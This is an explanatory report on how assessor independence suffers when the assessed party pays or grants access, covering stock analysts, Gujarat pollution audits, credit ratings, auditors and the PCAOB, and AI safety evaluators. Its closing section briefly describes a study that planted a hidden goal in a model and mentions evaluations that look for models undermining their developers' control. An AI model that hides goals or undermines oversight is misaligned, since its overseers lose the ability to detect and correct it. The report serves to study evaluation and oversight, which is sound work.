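Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy and two colleagues examined 438,000 recommendations from 463 banks and brokers. At the peak in 2000, 74% were "buy" and 2% were "sell", according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004). By the end of June 2003, 42% were "buy" and 17% were "sell".

Much of this change came before the rules. The share of "buy" ratings had already fallen from 74% to 60% by the middle of 2002. It fell to 45% in the second half of that year, when the requirement to publish the mix of ratings took effect, and by only three more points after that. Lehavy thought the rule was an important cause, but also attributed some of the fall to the weak economy and falling share prices.

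The Nasdaq index, which included many of the internet companies that analysts had recommended, lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. That fall could have lowered ratings even without reform. Analysts had honest reasons to downgrade companies whose prospects were collapsing. Banks also had less underwriting business to win with flattering ratings, because few companies could sell new shares.

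Some of the change may have been relabelling. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that many brokers replaced a five-level scale, typically running from "strong buy" to "strong sell", with a three-level one. A firm that changes its scale has to reassign all its ratings, and can move many of them down at once. Institutional Investor, a finance magazine, reported that Morgan Stanley went from 64% "buy" and no "sell" ratings to 33% "buy" and 22% "sell" in about a year, after it revamped its rating system.

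Madureira (2004) compared the first ten settlement banks with the next ten largest brokers. The settlement banks downgraded companies far more aggressively, which is hard to explain by the falling market alone because both groups faced it. But the settlement banks may only have wanted to look tough while regulators were watching, and a bank can do that by lowering all its ratings while still favouring its clients.

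### Did analysts still favour their banks' clients?

Kadan and colleagues compared affiliated and unaffiliated analysts before and after September 2002, following them until the end of 2004. After the rules, affiliated analysts' tendency to say "buy" more readily than unaffiliated ones largely disappeared, but they remained reluctant to issue negative ratings on clients.

Another study, by Barniv and colleagues, compared analysts' ratings with the share values implied by their own earnings forecasts. An analyst whose forecasts suggest that a share is cheap ought to recommend it. In the 1990s, however, ratings tended to be higher where the forecasts implied lower values. GAO reports that this relationship reversed after the research rules and the settlement, which suggests that analysts had begun to recommend shares that looked cheap on their own forecasts. But following their advice was no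 more profitable, because higher ratings still tended to precede lower returns, according to a summary of the same study in *Gender composition and conflicts of interest in the financial industry* (Charalambous, Duboisee De Ricquebourg and colleagues, 2025).

The most useful comparison is between banks that signed the settlement and banks that did not, because the industry rules applied to both. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller made this comparison using data from 1998 to 2009, a period that included a market recovery and a second crash. They measured how far each rating was above or below the median rating for the same company. They defined affiliation more broadly than most earlier researchers, counting banks that had sold a company's bonds or advised it on a merger as well as those that had sold its shares.

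Before the settlement, affiliated analysts at both the sanctioned banks and the others favoured their banks' clients. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, Larocque's (2017) summary of the results, reports that this bias then fell by as much as 81% at the twelve sanctioned banks. At the other banks, affiliated analysts kept giving clients more positive and fewer negative ratings. The switch to three-level rating scales did not explain the difference.

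This seems to conflict with Kadan and colleagues' finding that the bias in "buy" ratings largely disappeared. One likely reason for the difference is that the settlement banks did most of the investment banking in the US, so an average across all brokers mainly reflects those banks, where the bias fell most.

The remaining bias at the sanctioned banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. The analysts who replaced them showed none, and by 2009 the bias was gone. At the other banks, new analysts were as biased as old ones. Larocque concludes that the sanctioned banks changed their culture, hiring or training, and that the industry rules were "largely ineffective" at large banks outside the settlement.

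It is not clear which part of the settlement worked, because the same twelve banks all went through the investigations, fines, bad publicity, chaperones and physical separation. Larocque emphasises punishment, which gave banks that had already been caught more to lose from publishing biased research. If that is right, copying the settlement's firewall without a credible penalty might achieve much less.

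A comparison with other countries provides weaker evidence that the reforms worked. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2015) examined affiliated analysts' ratings around merger announcements. Over a 180-day period, their optimism fell significantly more in the US than elsewhere, as one would expect if the US reforms, and not only worldwide market conditions, had reduced it. The evidence for the 90 days before an announcement was mixed.

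Regulators had only weak evidence that the rules worked. From 2005 to 2010, FINRA took only ten enforcement actions over conflicts between research and banking. Its officials told GAO that the low number was a good sign, but examinations covering the research rules fell from 221 to 65 a year over the same period, and fewer examinations will find fewer violations. About 39% of the examinations found a deficiency, usually a minor one. One settlement bank admitted that its system for blocking electronic messages between analysts and bankers had failed for nearly nine months.

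### The bias that remained

Charalambous and colleagues looked for bias in target prices, which are analysts' forecasts of a share's price in 12 months. They used 63,754 targets that 3,402 analysts published between 2004 and 2014, after the settlement. An analyst counted as affiliated if their employer had led a share sale for the company within two years.

On average, affiliated analysts forecast a price rise 1.1 percentage points larger than unaffiliated analysts did, after allowing for differences between companies and analysts. For a $100 share, a typical unaffiliated analyst would set a target of about $121 and an affiliated analyst about $122. Affiliated analysts' targets were also about 1.5 percentage points more likely to turn out too high. The bias is small, though it is measured only against unaffiliated analysts.

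Analysts at sanctioned banks published lower target prices in general, but they favoured their banks' clients at least as much as analysts elsewhere did, which is less encouraging than Larocque's finding. The bias may have persisted more in target prices because the best-known analyst rankings don't include them, so an analyst risks less by inflating one. The two studies also define affiliation differently, which could explain some of the difference in their findings. Neither study covers the last decade.

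The paper was mainly about the share of women among a broker's analysts. A rise of 7.7 percentage points in that share was associated with a 4% to 12% fall in affiliated analysts' measured optimism, and the pattern held among male analysts alone. The researchers interpret this as an effect of workplace culture. Their interpretation fits Larocque's evidence that new recruits at sanctioned banks behaved differently, but brokers with more women may also have differed in other ways.

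Analysts also reported continuing pressure. In a survey by Brown and colleagues (2015), which Charalambous and colleagues cite, 44% said their success in generating underwriting business or trading commissions affected their pay. The rules were aimed at underwriting, but the question also covered trading commissions, so the result does not show how many firms broke the rules.

Since the settlement, many analysts have marked a few of their "buy" ratings as "top picks". Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues, in *Are Analyst “Top Picks” Informative?*, found that a portfolio of these shares beat its expected return by 17.6% a year, but they warn that conflicts can affect which shares analysts pick. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* reports that professional investors gained from the improvement in analysts' recommendations, while small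 investors fared less well.

### Less informative ratings and lost coverage

Researchers call a rating informative if share prices move when an analyst publishes it. Kadan and colleagues found that "buy" ratings became rarer and more informative after the rules, while neutral and negative ratings became more common and less informative. Overall, ratings became less informative. A "sell" rating was much less of a shock once negative ratings had risen from 2% to 17% of the total.

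Investors used to react strongly to a "sell" rating partly because they knew how reluctant analysts were to issue one. If analysts become more candid, each negative rating will move prices less, even though the full set of ratings will be a better guide to what analysts think. GAO reviewed four studies of how informative ratings were. Three found that rating changes moved prices less than before or about the same amount, and one found that they moved prices more.

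Results on other measures of quality were also inconclusive. Only one of three studies found that recommendations became more profitable to follow. One of two studies of earnings forecasts found less upward bias. The other, by Guan, Lu and Wong, found that investment bank analysts' forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts.

The loss of experienced staff may have contributed to this. In *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact*, Guan and colleagues also found that an exceptionally large number of star analysts left the profession because the settlement changed how banks could pay them.

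Other providers filled part of the gap. IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014) describes growth in independent research firms and in issuer-sponsored research, in which a company pays for coverage of its own shares. Issuer-sponsored research avoids the underwriting conflict but introduces another, because the company being assessed pays the assessor.

SEC staff found in 2022 that research coverage had also shrunk, particularly for small companies. The settlement may have contributed, but so may investors' move into index funds and the fall in trading commissions.

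Fund managers in the European Union used to pay for research and trading together. From January 2018, EU rules known as MiFID II made them pay for research separately, which weakened the link between an analyst's income and the trades their reports produced. Concern about lost coverage soon led governments to loosen the rules. The EU exempted research on smaller companies in 2021, and in 2024 it agreed to allow combined payments for research on companies of any size, with member states due to apply the change from June 2026. The UK also brought back combined payments in 2024.

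### Where the US rules stand in 2026

The settlement banks no longer have to follow the settlement's special terms. In March 2010 a federal court removed only the terms on pay, reporting lines and other matters that industry rules already covered. It then kept the chaperones, the physical separation and the ban on bankers' input into research budgets and coverage decisions. It also refused the banks' request to let analysts and bankers discuss market trends without a chaperone, because this would undermine the separation.

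GAO noted in 2012 that investors were protected to different degrees depending on their bank, and urged the SEC to consider extending the remaining terms to every firm. FINRA officials objected that some of those terms would be costly for small firms that had done nothing wrong. In 2015 FINRA replaced the NASD and NYSE rules with Rule 2241, which was broader than the old rules but did not require chaperones. The new rule also cut the quiet period after a company's first share sale from 40 days to 10.

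In June and December 2025, the banks asked the court to end the remaining terms, arguing in part that Rule 2241 had made them unnecessary. The SEC agreed on 5 December (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda called the requirements "outdated and costly" and said that ending them would make more research available (*Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). On 16 December, Judge Jennifer Rochon granted the request in the Merrill Lynch case.

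Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticised the decision in the *Wall Street Journal*, particularly the loss of the chaperones. FINRA's president, Robert Cook, replied in *Time to Move On* that Rule 2241 covers the same conflicts at the surviving settlement banks and more than 250 other firms. Under the rule, bankers cannot review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and analysts cannot solicit banking business. Firms must also have barriers that protect analysts from bankers, but they can decide when to use a chaperone.

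Cook points out that when FINRA punished analysts for soliciting a role in a share offering in 2014, several settlement banks were among the offenders. FINRA punished the misconduct under its own rules. This shows that the settlement sometimes failed to prevent misconduct, but not that it made no difference. In Larocque's comparison, client bias disappeared at the banks bound by both the settlement and the industry rules, and persisted at those bound only by the industry rules. However, those industry rules were narrower than Rule 2241, and the habits that banks developed under the settlement may outlast its terms. Researchers can now test this by checking whether the bias returns at those banks.

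Rule 2241 may change as well. SIFMA, a trade association for banks and brokers, recommended updates to it in *Form Meets Function* (July 2025). FINRA held a meeting on its research rules in January 2026, and its agenda of 12 October 2026 includes a plan to "streamline" them, though it was still gathering opinions and had not filed a proposal. FINRA cannot remove every restriction, because the Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires barriers between analysts and bankers, and only Congress can repeal that requirement.

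## What happens when a company chooses and pays its own assessor?

A bank could put its analysts in a separate unit because it had other income to pay them with. An audit firm can't be separated from its client in this way, because its income comes from the client, which also decides whether to rehire it. Most financial auditors and the largest credit rating agencies work under this auditee-pays model. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of.

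The strongest evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own assessors comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. When plants could no longer choose and pay their auditors, and other people rechecked the auditors' work, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Studies of credit ratings and company accounts have found smaller effects, and some have found none.

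### When leniency pays

An assessor who overlooks a problem may please the client but risks being found out. The assessor's expected gain is the increase in the chance of renewal times the value of the contract, and the expected loss is the chance of exposure times the damage to the assessor's reputation.

In a hypothetical example, an audit firm hopes to renew a $6 million contract. A critical report would give it a 60% chance of renewal, and a lenient one a 90% chance. Leniency therefore adds 0.3 × $6 million, or $1.8 million, in expected revenue. If exposure would cost the firm $10 million in lost business, leniency is profitable on average when the chance of exposure is below 18%.

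The firm might well expect the risk of exposure to be lower than 18%, since people seldom re-examine an audit unless the company gets into trouble. At a 5% chance of exposure, the damage would have to exceed $36 million for honesty to be the better financial choice.

A reformer can change any of these numbers. If someone else picks the next assessor, a lenient report no longer improves the chance of renewal, so the gain from leniency falls to zero. Repeating some of the assessor's tests raises the chance of exposure, and the power to revoke the assessor's licence raises the damage from exposure.

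This calculation is too simple in some ways. A reputation for leniency may attract other clients who want an easy audit, and one for rigour may attract clients who need investors to trust their accounts. The gain and the loss may also fall on different people, since a partner whose career depends on one large client gets much of the benefit of keeping it, but the whole firm suffers if the audit turns out to be bad. The risk of losing far more than its fees did not prevent an audit failure at Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. It earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000 and collapsed in 2002, after Enron's accounts proved misleading.

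### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme there has required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

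The scheme already had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke their certification for false reports. But the plants chose and paid them, and hardly anyone checked their work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

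The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes.

| Change | How it worked | Effect on the auditor's incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers picked the auditor by lottery, and the plant had to accept | The plant could not reward leniency with another contract |
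| Central payment | A common fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | The fee covered real measurements and did not depend on the result |
| Back-checks | Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced | False readings were more likely to come to light |
| Accuracy pay, second year only | The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest 40,000 or 35,000 | Accurate auditors earned more |

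Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust in boiler smoke), and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If plants had clustered just below the limit because they were complying as cheaply as possible, the colleges would have found them there too. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

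The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, but its auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band, where the colleges found 14%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from the new system using firms that were already more honest.

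A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group. J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

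Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because only the worst polluters risked serious penalties if an audit was accurate. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

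Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would keep attracting business even with back-checks, and if auditors were paid more without any checks, they could keep the extra money without doing better audits.

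The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. Auditors' pollution readings rose sharply at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so another change then could have caused the rise. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if the colleges had recently checked one of their other clients, perhaps because the firms had begun to expect checks everywhere.

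In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors, a set fee and rechecking by academic auditors, according to 3ie, the non-profit that supported the study. Software now picks the auditor, so officials can't steer a plant towards a friendly one. The plants still pay, but they don't choose the auditor or set the fee. 3ie thinks the reform was politically possible partly because the regulator, the plants and the auditors all agreed that the old system did not work. Such agreement may be rare where companies are happy with their auditors.

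Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. In Gujarat a second team could measure the same chimney within days and show that the first reading was wrong. Nobody can check so quickly whether a company's accounts are fair or a bond is safe. A financial auditor also needs time to learn a client's books, so the researchers suggest that financial audit assignments might have to last longer than a year.

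### Credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, with AAA as the top grade. Investors used to pay for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers (the companies that sell the bonds) in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models.

In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points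 in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same change more favourably. It finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies paid by investors, and concludes that the higher ratings were more informative. Both findings could be right. Issuers may tell an agency more when they are its customers, and the agency may still be slow to criticise them, as an underwriter's analyst may be with a client. But better information doesn't obviously explain why ratings rose only where the conflict was greatest.

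Duflo and colleagues cite a more recent comparison by Strobl and Xia (2011), who looked at companies rated by both an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

#### Competition between agencies

US politicians and regulators have often called for more competition between rating agencies. An assessor with rivals may try to win clients by being more accurate, but when its clients are the companies it assesses, it may also try to win them by giving more generous assessments.

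Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, the third-largest rating agency. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved where Fitch was strong and where it was weak.

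As Fitch's share of an industry rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond yields less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies with low ("speculative") grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with higher ("investment") grades. When Fitch's share was high, they were 2.2 times as likely.

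Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to industries' profitability or demand for debt, so it probably did not expand fastest in industries that were already doing well. They also found that accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, which suggests that defaults there were no harder to foresee. One of their explanations is that agencies protect their reputations for the sake of future profits. Competition reduces those profits, so an agency has less to lose from an inaccurate rating. It also lets a dissatisfied client switch to another agency.

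Other researchers disagree. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also used Fitch's market share but controlled differently for unobserved features of each industry, and found no relation between that share and the level of ratings. Evidence from government debt is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also finds that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business. The evidence doesn't show that competition always makes assessments worse, but it would be unsafe to assume that more assessors will improve them while clients choose their own.

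#### Shopping for the best rating

A company can get a flattering rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies estimate the chance that a simple bond will default at 3.9%, 4.0% and 4.1%, and the chance that a complicated bond will default at 2%, 4% and 6%. The average is 4% for both. If the issuer publishes only the most favourable estimate for each, investors see 3.9% for the simple bond, which is close to the average, but 2% for the complicated one, which is half the average.

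Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp built a theory on this idea and summarised it in a column for CEPR, a network of economists. They argue that issuers of simple assets do best to publish every rating, because the ratings nearly agree and the extra information reassures buyers. Once an asset is complex enough, the ratings differ so much that issuers do better to publish only the highest. This could explain why issuer-paid ratings caused no obvious trouble from the 1970s until banks began selling complicated packages of mortgages in the 2000s. Complexity also gives an agency more room to judge generously without breaking any rule.

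Complex debt packages defaulted much more often than simple corporate bonds with the same ratings, which fits the theory. But the agencies may also have made honest mistakes about products with almost no track record. Skreta and Veldkamp accept that such mistakes probably contributed, but they point out that independent mistakes would have made some ratings too low, so if honest error was the main cause, the agencies must have shared a wrong assumption.

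Duflo and colleagues cite evidence from inside one agency that is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared the business-oriented team that rated complex debt packages with a separate team that monitored them. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that regulators need to address both ratings shopping and the agencies' own incentives, since either can inflate published ratings on its own. In 2008 rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge upfront. That made it harder for an issuer to pay only for ratings it liked, but issuers still chose the agency.

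Charging investors instead would create other conflicts. For example, an investor who already owns a bond gains from a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which the investment positions of an agency's clients biased its ratings. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating themselves.

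### Consulting fees and long relationships

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, of which $27 million was for work other than the audit. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, so that managers would no longer choose who checked their work.

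Researchers disagree about whether consulting income made audits worse. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) studied the auditors' fees that US companies began to publish in 2001. They found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. These companies also made larger accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgement. Both can be signs that managers are manipulating profits. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that the result depended heavily on how researchers measured the adjustments. After allowing for companies' performance, they found no systematic evidence that the fees had compromised auditors.

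Two other studies looked at more direct signs of a bad audit. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned high consulting fees from companies in financial distress were no less likely to warn that the company might not survive. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. They found no clear link between restatements and fees for designing financial systems or for internal audit work, both of which Congress had restricted. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer restatements, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business, while those that bought miscellaneous other services from their auditor had more.

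These results weaken the case that consulting was the main problem. They don't show that auditors were independent, because every auditor in the studies depended on the client for the audit fee. As with stock analysts, comparing auditors with one another can't reveal a bias they all share.

A long relationship may also make an auditor too trusting. The Sarbanes–Oxley rules require the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it.

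Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found some support for changing audit partners in China, where they could see how often auditors had corrected companies' draft accounts. Corrections were more common in a departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partner may have become stricter because a colleague was about to look through the files. In the US, however, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used confidential data from the audit regulator and found no general decline in audit quality during a partner's five years, and little improvement after a change. The new partner still works for the same firm and wants to keep the same client, so perhaps a large effect was never likely.

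Moore, Tetlock and colleagues would not expect small adjustments like these to be enough. If "moral seduction" leads auditors to favour clients without noticing, most auditors never calculate whether leniency benefits them.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors read ambiguous accounting cases. They imagined working either for the company that had prepared the accounts or for another company doing business with it. Those who imagined working for the first company were about 30% more likely to approve its accounting, even though no fee or future contract was at stake. Real audits have safeguards that the experiment lacked, such as review by colleagues and the risk that investors will sue, but they also involve years of contact with the client and a great deal of money.

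The three researchers proposed hiring auditors for a fixed term. The client could not dismiss them during the term or rehire them afterward. This would remove the reward for leniency in the calculation above and limit how close the auditor and client could become.

The Gujarat experiment doesn't show how much audit bias is unconscious. Changing the incentives had a large effect, but an auditor who reports a measurement that nobody took presumably knows the report is false. Auditors of company accounts face more questions on which an honest person could persuade themselves of either answer.

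### Inspecting the auditors

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that oversees the auditors of US-listed companies. It sets standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose individual audits and review the auditor's files, so a firm can be penalised for a bad audit even if the client never collapses. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

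Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the US to test whether inspection improves audits. Some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors. Auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it agrees with what happened in Gujarat when auditors expected checks.

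Inspectors can have conflicts too. Around 2015 to 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG and from one PCAOB employee who hoped to join. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

The PCAOB doesn't have to win clients. Listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees, which Thomson Reuters reports total $306 million for 2026, including $280.3 million from the companies. Payers can't withhold the money if they dislike an inspection. But the SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its board, so the PCAOB depends on whichever government is in office.

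That dependence has mattered recently. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but this failed in the Senate. In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52% and other members' by 42%. CFO Brew (2026) reported that SEC chairman Paul Atkins described the cut as a check on the board's "considerable authority" over audit firms. He also said that the board's mission "remains crucial", according to CFO Dive. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the SEC also removed four of the five board members and made Demetrios Logothetis chair.

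In June, Logothetis set out plans to overhaul the PCAOB's inspections and its new quality control standard, according to Cohn's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026). By August, the PCAOB was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, Cohn reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

The PCAOB still disciplines auditors. In November 2026 it revoked the registration of 97 firms, its largest mass revocation, according to *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026). It also created five enforcement units, including one named "super intelligence", according to *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026).

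Audits seem to be getting better. Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026) reports that PCAOB staff found continued improvement across a broad range of firms in their 2025 inspections. Those inspections came before the budget cut and the new chair's plans, so they can't show whether audits will stay as good under lighter oversight. If the PCAOB changes how it inspects, a later fall in the number of deficiencies will be harder to interpret.

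## What do AI safety evaluators depend on the labs for?

Unlike financial auditors, who depend on their clients mainly for fees, AI safety evaluators depend on labs more for access to unreleased models, free computing and permission to publish. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, takes no money from AI companies, but it acknowledges that needing good relations with them affected a report it published in 2026. No published study has measured whether this dependence makes evaluators' findings more favourable to labs.

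### Fees, donations and free computing

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay every outside assessor, either in money or in credits to use its models. It says that payment never depends on the results and that some assessors decline it. An assessor who accepts payment still has a reason to want another contract.

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, is among the evaluators that take no fee from the labs. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it was willing to take money from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as their donations made up less than half of its funding.

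METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from labs. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and labs normally charge for them. METR uses the free ones for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a lab that withdrew them would disrupt more than METR's evaluation of that lab. METR's funding page does not state the tokens' value, so readers cannot compare it with the donations METR receives. In a short statement on conflicts of interest, METR promises to reduce them where possible and to disclose any remaining ones in the relevant report.

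Transluce, another non-profit, does take donations from lab employees. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce received nothing from the labs themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations, though its policy allows both. No funder may control what it publishes.

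Those donations came to 38% of Transluce's income, while accountants start to worry when a single client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. The comparison is imperfect, because donors who act separately can't threaten to withdraw all their money at once, as a single client can. But many lab employees own shares in their employer, so a report that lowered a lab's value could also reduce how much its employees can give.

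Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, as clients do in established industries. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating that company.

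Relying on donations had been difficult. Apollo Research (2024) reported that its leaders spent much of their time fundraising and were still looking for long-term donors who would give seven-figure sums.

In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) describes a first round of investment led by the venture capital firm 50Y, and a new team that builds tools for monitoring AI agents. Apollo is first seeking customers among the leading developers or users of such agents. A lab could therefore buy Apollo's software while Apollo evaluates the lab's models, much as Enron bought consulting from its auditor. Apollo's ban on outside grants and investments does not mention product sales. As a safeguard, Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent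 of the company and its funders, and it will reserve a second if the board grows to six.

Goodfire is a commercial firm that studies the internal workings of models. In November 2026 OpenAI chose it, along with Apollo, METR and Transluce, for a programme of "embedded" assessments, in which outside staff work inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and comments that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. A possible sale is a far larger financial interest than any evaluation fee, although Goodfire's refusal suggests that its owners were not simply hoping to be bought.

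### Access to models, records and staff

Evaluators that take no money from the labs still depend on them for access to models. In 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later asked people not to call this work an audit. It had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks), and it never had access to the final version, which was more capable in some relevant ways.

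A lab can influence an evaluator's verdict by choosing what the evaluator sees. In a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded. One team, like most outside evaluators, could only ask the model questions. It failed, so even an honest report from that team would have said that it found nothing.

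In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Critics say the programme announced two months later offers much less. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors' access is very narrow and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal messages. If Apollo's assessors are approached by an employee who is not on a pre-approved list, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

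According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff were to spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to undermine their developers' control. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in September, Apollo cautioned that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the lab's decisions.

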